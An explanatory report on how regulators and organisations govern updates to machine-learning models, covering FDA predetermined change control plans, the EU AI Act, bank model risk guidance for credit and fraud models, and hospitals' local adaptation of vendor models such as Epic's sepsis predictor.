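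In another example, a maker updates software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists the change, but the maker has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. The update therefore needs a new submission, even if it works well.

A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. A maker can still choose not to make a planned change, or submit it for ordinary review instead.

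Manufacturers must usually file a new submission to change the plan itself. Otherwise, a company could get approval for a strict test and later replace it with an easier one.

### Automatic and local changes

A plan must state whether each change will be automatic or manual. The guidance covers both, but the FDA commits only to "consider" plans with automatic changes. It notes that these changes add complexity, suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on how far they can go, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying.

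The maker must also estimate how often the device will change. The FDA allows for anything from continuous adaptation during use to updates once a year or less often, which it describes as leaving a device "primarily 'locked'".

If sites will receive different changes, the manufacturer has to explain what local conditions justify them. In a version of the ventilator example that stays within its plan, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the retrained model only at the sites where it applies. The labelling must describe each site's version. These rules concern changes by the manufacturer, and a hospital that alters a model itself faces separate questions about its duties.

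### Fibresolve, a device updated under its plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that doctors can struggle to distinguish from more than 200 other lung conditions. The FDA authorised the device in 2024, together with a predetermined change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan.

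Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the outputs of the two networks. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 alone, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the study.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

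| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without IPF) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It found three more of the 83 cases and raised three fewer false alarms, but neither improvement was statistically significant. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and version 2 classified eight of them correctly. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

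The study also reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. The test seems to have compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, and not how often each version was right. The p-value therefore doesn't show that the versions were equally accurate.

A margin of 10 points is wide for a device that finds 41% of cases. With a large enough sample, a version that found only 32% could have passed, even though it would find about a fifth fewer cases than version 1. The wide margin made little difference here, because the confidence interval suggests any loss of sensitivity was at most about one point.

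The maker had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1. Testing both versions on the same people makes the comparison more precise, and none of these patients were in the training data. But if the maker keeps using this group, later versions could gradually become fitted to it. The records also date from 2018 or earlier, so they can't show how well either version works on current patients.

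Employees of the maker, IMVARIA, co-wrote the study. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not a new, independent validation. An outside group could provide stronger evidence by testing both versions on recent patients.

The developers trained Fibresolve's new network on the same group of patients as version 1, not on patients the device had assessed in use. The plan let them release a design that was better, or at least no worse, but the update did not adapt the device to changes in the population.

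Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that without a plan, such improvements could take years to reach patients. The FDA typically takes about five months to decide, which would probably be only part of that time. A maker might save more time if the plan let it use stored cases instead of the new clinical study the FDA would otherwise have wanted.

### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, but published counts differ. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 among 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counted 28 in 2024 alone, while *Predetermined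 Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reported only 15 up to the end of that year.

| Study | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Carvalho and colleagues | To end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |

The different periods explain part of the gap. Carvalho and colleagues included decades in which no maker could have had a plan, and the FDA authorised the first one only in the third quarter of 2023. But the periods don't explain why one study found 28 plans in a single year while another found 15 by the end of that year.

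The studies may have counted different things. Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries by hand and recorded whether each device included a plan. Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases to identify authorised plans. A summary might mention a plan without making clear whether the FDA had authorised it, so counting from summaries could give a higher total. The published descriptions do not establish whether the counts differed in this way.

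The lower count for 2024 fits better with the three-year total. If the FDA had authorised 15 plans by the end of 2024, the other 28 in Dabek and colleagues' total would date from 2025. The FDA authorised about 335 AI devices that year, so the share with plans would have risen to about 8% after the final guidance. If the FDA had instead authorised 28 plans in 2024, only 15 would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, so use would have fallen just as the rules became clearer. That seems less likely, though the studies may not have used identical lists of devices.

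Public information about existing plans is often incomplete. Eglovitch reports that it included a list of modifications for 90% of plans and a modification protocol for 83%, but all the elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for in only 72%. A hospital might therefore buy a device knowing that it can change but not what tests a new version has to pass.

### Why so few makers use them

Plans are optional. Makers can still submit each significant update for ordinary review, and some do. Almarie and colleagues found that 20 of the 159 devices that went through 510(k) review in 2024 used the "special" form, which is for changes to a maker's own product. The small number of plans therefore does not mean that few devices change.

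A plan also requires foresight. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on European law, notes that makers can include only changes they anticipate when they apply, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative devices. A company may know that it will want to retrain its model but not which new architecture or input will prove useful in three years. The FDA may reject a plan that describes the change too broadly, but a plan that describes it too narrowly may not cover the change the company ends up needing.

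The maker also has to do this work early, when it may be in a hurry to start selling. It has to design tests for products that do not exist yet and answer the FDA's questions about them. If the maker and the FDA can't agree, the FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A company that needs its first clearance to attract investors might well do so, or leave the plan out from the start.

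Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to manage changing models under the FDA's expectations. This was more plausible in 2024, when the guidance was a draft for most of the year, than it is now. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience could obtain plans, and concluded that "unidentified barriers" remained. Both studies relied on FDA records, which do not show why a company chose not to apply, so interviews with makers would provide better evidence.

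### Europe and other countries

The European Union's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the first conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. A change meets this definition only if it also affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose.

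Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. European law explicitly covers continuous learning, while American law covers planned changes in general and lets the FDA decide which to accept.

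Carvalho and colleagues criticise the European rules as vague. The Act does not explain in practical terms how large an unplanned change must be before it affects compliance. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on this. The FDA's guidance is much more detailed, with worked examples and questions for makers to answer.

The European Act, however, is more explicit about feedback loops. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any resulting feedback loops.

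The FDA's guidance has no equivalent. The agency asks makers whether errors in their reference answers are linked to errors in the model, but not whether the model's alerts have changed the outcomes used for retraining. Unless a reviewer raised the problem, a vendor could follow its plan exactly and still release a version that gives low risk scores to patients the old version's alerts had saved.

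The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet. A regulation revised their timetable in July 2026. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as assessing emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Under Europe's Medical Device Regulation, an update to a device may require a new assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell static models. A proposed reform would add change control plans to that regulation as well.

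Canada and the United Kingdom joined the FDA in publishing five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans in 2023, as Carvalho and colleagues note. Since 2020, Japan has had its own system, IDATEN, for confirming plans in advance. The IMDRF has finalised a document on how regulators can adopt plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Shared principles could make it easier for a maker to use one plan in several countries, but each regulator would still have to authorise it.

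### How much continuous learning a plan allows

So far, plans have mainly let makers release fixed versions faster. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". A plan removes the wait for the FDA's decision, but the maker still has to test each change.

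Testing limits how often a model can change. Each test of the deterioration model needs about 5,000 patients with known outcomes. A hospital that scores 100 patients a day would take 50 days to provide them, so it could test about seven versions a year if each test used new cases. A vendor with data from 20 such hospitals could test a version every two and a half days. If the model updated after every patient, even that vendor could not collect 5,000 new cases before each update.

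Continuous learning would fit a plan more easily if the vendor could test the full range of possible models in advance. For example, the vendor could freeze the deterioration model except for its intercept, which software would adjust to raise or lower all risk estimates together. The plan would limit the adjustment to 0.5 in either direction on the log-odds scale.

The hospital alerts a nurse when the corrected risk reaches 20%. Depending on the correction setting, that threshold would correspond to an original risk of between 13% and 29% across the permitted range. The vendor could measure sensitivity and specificity at both ends of the range before release. On those test patients, every setting in between would give results between the two.

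The FDA could then authorise the range, and the software could adjust the intercept after every patient without reaching an untested setting. This narrow form of continuous learning could correct the kind of miscalibration that many frozen models develop. It would not let the model learn to use a new warning sign or to read images from a new scanner.

If the patients changed enough, sensitivity could fall below the tested limits even with the intercept inside its permitted range. A feedback loop could also push the intercept steadily towards its lower limit, because successful treatment would make the original predictions look too high. The vendor would therefore need to keep checking outcomes and have a rule for stopping the adjustments.

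## How banks validate changes to credit and fraud models

A bank can usually retrain the model it uses to accept or refuse credit card applicants without outside permission. Its own staff test and approve the change, and supervisors may later examine how well they did so. The main exception is models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, for which supervisors in the European Union and the United Kingdom must approve the larger changes.

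### The guidance in force

From 2011 until 17 April 2026, the main American guidance was a joint document known as SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and OCC 2011-12 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

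The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) sets out the current principles for managing model risk. Regulators do not enforce these principles or criticize a bank solely for departing from them, but they can act if a bank's poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

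The guidance covers AI models except generative ones and agentic ones, which can take actions by themselves. It therefore applies to a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, but not to a customer service chatbot built on a language model. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework on AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The uses it covers include credit decisions and fraud detection, but the OCC (2026) considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems. According to Newsroom America (2026), the framework places no new expectations on banks.

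British guidance is more detailed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models, but it covers all the models those banks use. Its principles are expectations too, and the PRA clarified in April 2026 that meeting them is not a condition for getting a capital model approved, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA finalises low impact amendments to PRA rules and policy material*.

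### One change from proposal to release

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a card applicant will default within a year, and accepts applicants whose estimated risk is below 5%. Self-employed customers have been defaulting more often than the model predicted. The developers propose retraining the model on newer records and adding an input for how much an applicant's income varies from month to month.

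The bank first decides whether the change is material. Under SS1/23, each bank should have written criteria for this, but it can choose its own. This bank might call a change material if it adds an input, alters more than 2% of decisions, or moves the average predicted risk by more than 5% of its value. The proposal adds an input, so it is material and gets a full review. The PRA expects the depth of review to depend on how material the change is and on the model's *tier*, a rating of its importance and complexity.

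The developers then test the new version on records they did not use for training. SS1/23 calls for tests under a variety of economic conditions, and for a comparison of the old and new versions' outputs with what customers did. Here the developers would want to know whether predictions improved for self-employed applicants, and whether they got worse for anyone else.

A separate team of validators repeats some of this work and looks for what the developers missed. Under SS1/23, validators should have no part in building the model and no stake in whether the bank approves it. The American agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The PRA expects banks with approved capital models to give validators and developers separate reporting lines, while the American agencies put more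 weight on the rigour of the review than on how the teams are organised.

Next the bank can run the new version, the *challenger*, beside the current one, the *champion*. At first the challenger scores every applicant, but the bank doesn't use its scores to make decisions. The bank can check whether the challenger's inputs arrive properly and how often the two versions disagree, but it cannot fully determine which is better. Suppose each version would accept 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and they agree on 5,600 of those. The bank will see whether the 400 people accepted only by the champion repay, but not whether the 400 accepted only by the challenger would have, because it never lends to them.

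The bank could compare the versions fairly by letting each decide for a random half of applicants. If the new version lowers the default rate from 3% to 2.5%, the bank needs about 17,000 loans in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It must then wait a year for the outcomes. A bank that needs to decide sooner might approve the new version based on past records and use the live comparison as a later check.

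A committee or a named individual decides whether to release a new version. Validators make recommendations and, under SS1/23, should be able to raise concerns with the board, but they do not necessarily have a veto. If the bank has given it the power, the risk department may restrict how staff use a model or approve it only on conditions. One senior manager is accountable for the whole system. Because several people can stop a bad version, it helps if the bank has agreed in advance whose decision is final.

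The American guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. SS1/23 also allows temporary exceptions, with senior management's support.

After releasing a model change, a bank needs a way to reverse it. In its slides for banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests approving fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, having kill switches. Restoring the old credit model changes only future decisions, so if the bank takes nine months to discover that the new version underestimates risk, it still holds the bad loans made in that time.

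A bank can also correct a model's output without changing the model. It might multiply the predicted risk of every self-employed applicant by 1.3 while the developers work on a better version. The PRA calls this a *post-model adjustment*. It expects banks to report results with and without the adjustment, and to consider whether the model is flawed if they keep adjusting for the same weakness.

### Models that recalibrate themselves

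This process depends on somebody proposing a change. SS1/23 does not forbid *dynamic* models, which adapt or recalibrate automatically as new data arrive, but it requires banks to test material changes to them, including changes that become material only over time.

During the consultation, some banks objected that recalculating performance tests automatically would need too much computing power and might be impractical for some models, such as those used in algorithmic trading. The PRA merged two overlapping paragraphs in response but still expected banks to recalculate the tests automatically. It was concerned that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody had tested.

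Suppose the credit model recalibrates every month, and each time its average predicted risk falls by 1% of its value. Each change is well below the bank's 5% limit, but after a year the average has fallen by 11%, from 4% to about 3.5%. If the bank instead compares each version with the last one its validators fully tested, the cumulative fall passes 5% in the sixth month and triggers a review. The remedy for bio-creep in medical models is much the same.

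The bank would also need to track how many decisions differ from those of the last fully tested version, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. The average could stay at 4% while the model started refusing hundreds of people it used to accept and accepting as many it used to refuse.

The PRA's slides, presented to 21 firms in October 2025, suggest that some banks would catch such changes late. Banks often monitored models at a frequency based on their tier, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. The regulator considered current monitoring of AI models too infrequent and warned that checking a dynamic model every six months might not be enough. In the example, a six-month check would find the problem just after it became material, but a model that changed 1% a week would differ from its tested version by about 23% after six months.

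### Changes that European supervisors must approve

A bank must hold capital in proportion to its *risk-weighted exposures*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, a bank with permission can use its own models to estimate those risks. This creates a conflict of interest, because a model that predicts fewer defaults lets the bank hold less capital. European law therefore sorts changes to these models into three groups. A bank needs approval for material changes, must give two months' notice of some others, and need only report the rest after making them.

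Under a 2014 EU regulation, a change is material if it lowers the bank's total risk-weighted exposures for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or those the model covers by at least 15%. Article 5, *Changes to the IRB approach not considered material* (2014), requires two months' notice for a change that lowers the exposures the model covers by at least 5%. During that time the supervisor can object and reclassify the change as material.

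Suppose a bank has €100 billion of these exposures in total, and its mortgage model covers €20 billion of them.

| Fall caused by the change | Share of the model's exposures | Share of the bank's total | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.8 billion | 4% | 0.8% | Report it afterwards |
| €1.2 billion | 6% | 1.2% | Give two months' notice |
| €1.6 billion | 8% | 1.6% | Get approval |

Only decreases count towards these thresholds, so a retrained model that made the bank hold more capital would not cross them, however inaccurate it was. The regulation also lists types of change that need approval or notice whatever their effect on capital.

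That list has proved too long, and the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) proposes to shorten it and rely more on the thresholds. Banks would always need approval for three kinds of fundamental change: certain changes to the definition of default, a full redevelopment of the model, and a new method of quantifying risk. They would normally only have to give notice when adding an input or changing the weight of an existing one, unless the change crossed a threshold or significantly altered how the model ranks or groups borrowers. Many routine retrainings would therefore no longer need approval.

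The report also clarifies that changing the data used to develop or calibrate a model counts as a change, but running an approved model on the latest data about current borrowers does not, even if the capital figure changes. The EBA sent its proposal to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, and the old list applies until the Commission endorses and publishes the new one.

### A retrained model can change the reasons for refusal

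The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or explain how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. Testing a model's accuracy does not check whether a lender meets this requirement. The requirement comes from a statute, so the withdrawal of the OCC's 1997 scoring guidance did not affect it.

Lenders commonly base the reasons they give for a refusal on whatever lowered the applicant's score most. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points and gets 560. In the original model, she loses 45 points for high card balances and 20 for having several cards near their limits. People with one of these problems often have the other, so retraining can shift weight between them without much effect on the total. The retrained model also gives her 560, but takes off 25 points for balances and 40 for the number of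 cards near their limits. The lender would refuse her using either version, and the two might have the same AUROC, but the main reason in her letter would change.

If an applicant acts on the letter by paying down her largest balance and applies again six months later, the retrained model may raise her score much less than the old one would have.

More complex models add a second difficulty, because lenders need a separate technique, such as SHAP or LIME, to estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The PRA's slides warn that these techniques assume the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. When inputs are related, the techniques can rank their importance incorrectly. If the reasons given for decisions change after a model is retrained, the model might be treating applicants differently, or the explanation might just be unstable.

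Validators can check for this by running both versions on the same refused applicants and counting how often the main reasons differ. They should also check the letters. The credit model in the earlier example gained an input for variable income. If the bank released it without writing a matching reason, some applicants would get a letter that left out the true cause of their refusal. If the bank went back to the old model, it would also have to restore the old reasons.

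### Why fraud models need faster updates

Criminals look for weaknesses in fraud models, whereas borrowers don't usually change their behaviour because a bank has retrained its credit model. If criminals discover that a bank rarely blocks online payments under $50, they can make thousands of them. The bank's records of past fraud then become a poor guide to future fraud, and a locked model gives criminals as long as they need to find its weaknesses.

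Evidence also arrives sooner for fraud models than for credit models. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and each of two models decides on half of them. If the old version catches 60% of fraud and the new one 65%, the bank needs about 1,500 frauds in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes three days. Customers may then take a few weeks to notice and report payments they did not make. A credit test of similar reliability needed 34,000 loans and took a year.

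Updating a fraud model quickly is also risky, because the model makes so many decisions. At a bank that handles about a million genuine payments a day, a faulty update that raised the share blocked from 0.2% to 0.5% would block about 3,000 more of them daily. If the bank first released the update to 1% of payments, the fault would block about 30 more a day, and staff could stop the release before most customers noticed. Retraining only on recent fraud can also make a model worse at detecting older methods, which criminals may try again, so validators need to keep old cases in the test set.

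A bank could respond to a new fraud without changing its model by adding a simple rule, such as blocking gift card purchases over $500 from a device the customer has never used. The American guidance excludes rules with no statistical theory behind them from its definition of a model, so a bank can add one without the checks the guidance recommends for models. The PRA is more cautious and asks banks to consider applying parts of SS1/23 to complex rules that materially affect business decisions, giving financial crime systems as an example. That seems sensible, since a few hundred interacting rules may be harder to understand than one model.

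Neither the American guidance nor SS1/23 sets an interval for retraining fraud models or estimates how much more fraud a bank would catch by retraining faster. A bank can estimate this from its own records by replaying two years of payments, retraining one copy of the model every month and another every quarter, and comparing how much fraud each catches at the same rate of false alarms. When retraining each copy, the bank has to use only fraud that customers had already reported, or the replay will exaggerate the benefit of frequent updates. Even then, the replay cannot show how criminals would have responded to a model that changed more often.

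### Whether validation takes too long

Banks complain that validation can take so long that a model is out of date by the time they release it. How serious this is depends on the other sources of delay. The newest cases a model learned from are already old when training starts, because the bank had to wait for their outcomes, and they get older during validation and while the version is in use. Their average age over the time a version is in use is the wait for outcomes, plus the validation time, plus half the interval between releases.

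The figures below, in weeks, are illustrative.

| Model | Wait for outcomes | Validation | Half the release interval | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, quarterly release | 4 | 8 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Fraud, quarterly release, fast validation | 4 | 1 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Fraud, weekly release | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Credit, yearly release | 52 | 8 | 26 | 86 |
| Credit, yearly release, fast validation | 52 | 1 | 26 | 79 |

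Cutting validation from eight weeks to one makes the fraud model's data 38% fresher, a bigger improvement than going from quarterly to weekly releases. The same cut makes the credit model's data only 8% fresher, so a lender would gain little by rushing validation of its credit model, and its lending mistakes would stay on its books for years.

The complaint is best supported where supervisors must approve the change. Thiele, in *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, puts European approval times at 12 to 18 months or more. Thiele writes for a consultancy that advises banks, but the regulator largely agrees. When it announced its reform, the EBA (2026) said that long approval times had delayed fixes for known deficiencies as well as improvements. The strict approval rule therefore kept some faulty models in use for longer. The EBA's report adds that the volume of applications left supervisors with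 less capacity to investigate problems they had found themselves. British banks seem to have had similar trouble, since the PRA made faster approval of capital model changes one of its priorities for 2026 (Financial Institutions News, *PRA publishes 2026 supervisory plans*, 2026).

For other models, the delay comes mostly from the banks' own procedures. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that cautious risk departments could hold up AI projects, but disagreed about whether they were too cautious. Some blamed a shortage of skilled people. Several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their strongest objection was that traditional validation, which involves understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative and agentic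 systems spread, though this objection applies less to a credit model with 20 inputs.

Supervisors have evidence that banks' controls fail, but not of how much the failures cost. The PRA found cases where a bank's policy rated all AI models as at least medium in complexity but its inventory listed some as low. A model placed in too low a tier may get a lighter review and less frequent monitoring. Banks also often tested models on clean data and then used them on messier data, so the test results looked too good. The PRA's slides don't give the number of banks involved or link any of these faults to a loss.

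The PRA overstates the case when it attributes declining performance to poor testing during development. Frozen medical models declined as their patients changed, and a bank could not have predicted next year's fraud by testing its model better before release.

Several participants in the Bank of England's discussions wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. A bank could do this with a fraud model by having its validators approve the equivalent of a predetermined change control plan, with pass marks for routine retraining that are checked automatically. It would have to monitor the model much more closely than many banks now do. A bank that retrained weekly and reviewed performance every six months would release about 26 versions between reviews.

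## Hospitals that adapt a vendor's model to their own patients

A hospital often buys a model that the vendor developed and tested on other hospitals' patients, whereas a bank usually tests a credit model on its own customers. The same locked model can work well at one hospital and badly at another.

Many differences between hospitals can cause this. One hospital may see more disease than another, or disease that is harder to recognise. Its laboratory may take longer to return a blood count that the model relies on. Its nurses may record breathing rates every eight hours instead of every hour, and its doctors may define the outcome differently.

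If a hospital differs only in having fewer cases of a disease, the model may rank patients as well as before but raise too many false alarms, and a new threshold can help. Changing the threshold can't fix the poorer ranking that results when local cases look different from those in the training data. That loss isn't always large. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* reports that models built for one health system lost up to 4.1% of their AUROC at others.

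### Moving the threshold

Suppose a vendor sells the deterioration model to two hospitals with the threshold set at 20%. At Hospital A, 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same rate as where the vendor developed the model. At Hospital B, 20 of every 1,000 do. Assume the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both hospitals.

Nurses at Hospital A answer about two alerts for every patient who deteriorates, while nurses at Hospital B answer seven and may start to ignore alerts. Hospital B therefore raises its alert threshold to 35%, which lowers sensitivity to 65% and raises specificity to 96%. Hospital A has enough nurses to answer more alerts, so it lowers its threshold to 10%, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

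| Hospital | Threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 20% | 170 | 80 | 20 |
| A, after | 10% | 270 | 90 | 10 |
| B, before | 20% | 114 | 16 | 4 |
| B, after | 35% | 52 | 13 | 7 |

Staff at Hospital A answer 100 more alerts and find ten more patients, while staff at Hospital B answer 62 fewer alerts but miss three more patients. Whether that trade is worthwhile for Hospital B depends on how busy its nurses are and whether anyone else would notice those three patients in time.

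### Recalibrating and retraining

Moving the threshold leaves the risk estimates wrong. Because deterioration is rarer at Hospital B, a patient with a displayed risk of 20% has an actual risk of about 4%. The vendor can recalibrate the model by subtracting 1.69 from the log-odds of every prediction, but the hospital then has to choose its threshold again. A corrected risk of 20% corresponds to 58% on the old scale, so keeping the threshold at 20% would remove far more alerts than the change in the table.

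If the ranking is poor, someone has to change how the model uses its inputs. The mildest such change to a neural network is to retrain only the last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers extract. ResNet50, a common imaging network, has about 25 million weights, but for a yes-or-no answer only about 2,000 are in the last layer. A hospital can fit those with far fewer cases than it would need to retrain the whole network. Retraining the last layer can make the model give less weight to a certain texture on local scans, but it can't make the model detect a texture that the earlier layers don't extract.

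This approach worked better than partial retraining for the retinal model RETFound, but it left Burgon and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier unable to adapt to new patients.

The most extensive option is to retrain every weight on local records, starting either from the vendor's weights or from scratch. This can correct the most but needs the most data. Retraining may make the model less accurate for other hospitals' patients, which matters little if the new version will never be used elsewhere. A more serious problem is that the model may lose its ability to recognize a rare disease missing from the local records, since a patient with that disease may arrive next year.

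### Three approaches at four NHS trusts

In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared some of these options at four NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. At each trust they trained a small neural network to tell from blood tests and vital signs whether an emergency patient had COVID-19. They then tested each network at the other three trusts in three ways: unchanged, with a new threshold chosen on local patients to reach 85% sensitivity, and with all its weights fine-tuned on half of the local training data. The table shows the imported models' average results at each trust.

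| Trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

The new threshold produced nearly all of the gain in sensitivity, though Yang and colleagues warn that it can also increase false positives. Fine-tuning improved the ranking by only 0.007 to 0.020. A hospital that mainly wants to miss fewer cases might therefore get most of the benefit without changing the model's weights.

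At the three larger trusts, networks trained from scratch on the trust's own patients ranked those patients slightly better than fine-tuned imported networks did. At Bedfordshire, the imported network scored higher, 0.925 against 0.902. The Bedfordshire test set contained only 29 patients with COVID-19, so the difference could easily be due to chance, although an imported network would be expected to do better at a trust with little data of its own.

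The "unchanged" models also used some local data. The researchers rescaled each trust's readings using that trust's own averages, because they assumed the original hospital would not share its figures. A vendor's product that applied the original scaling everywhere might have done better or worse.

An unchanged model has the advantage that a hospital can use it on the first day, without waiting for local cases. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the unchanged model and adapting it as local cases accumulate.

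### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, switched from one fixed sepsis prediction model for all hospitals to a model trained at each site. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 1, released in 2018, was a regression model with the same coefficients everywhere, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught.

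*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of version 1, so at worst it ranked patients no better than chance. The model was probably weak partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects sepsis already, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor had just decided.

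Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

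*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 of the model on its own past patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers found the threshold at which each site's version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

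| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But local training may not be the reason, because Epic also changed the type of model, addressed earlier problems with its method and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. All four sites had tuned their versions, so the study did not measure how well an untuned version 2 would have done.

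Differences between the sites also remained after local training. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, where the threshold was 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that begin before patients arrive than those that begin in hospital, which tend to be more complicated. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, where fewer cases began in the emergency department.

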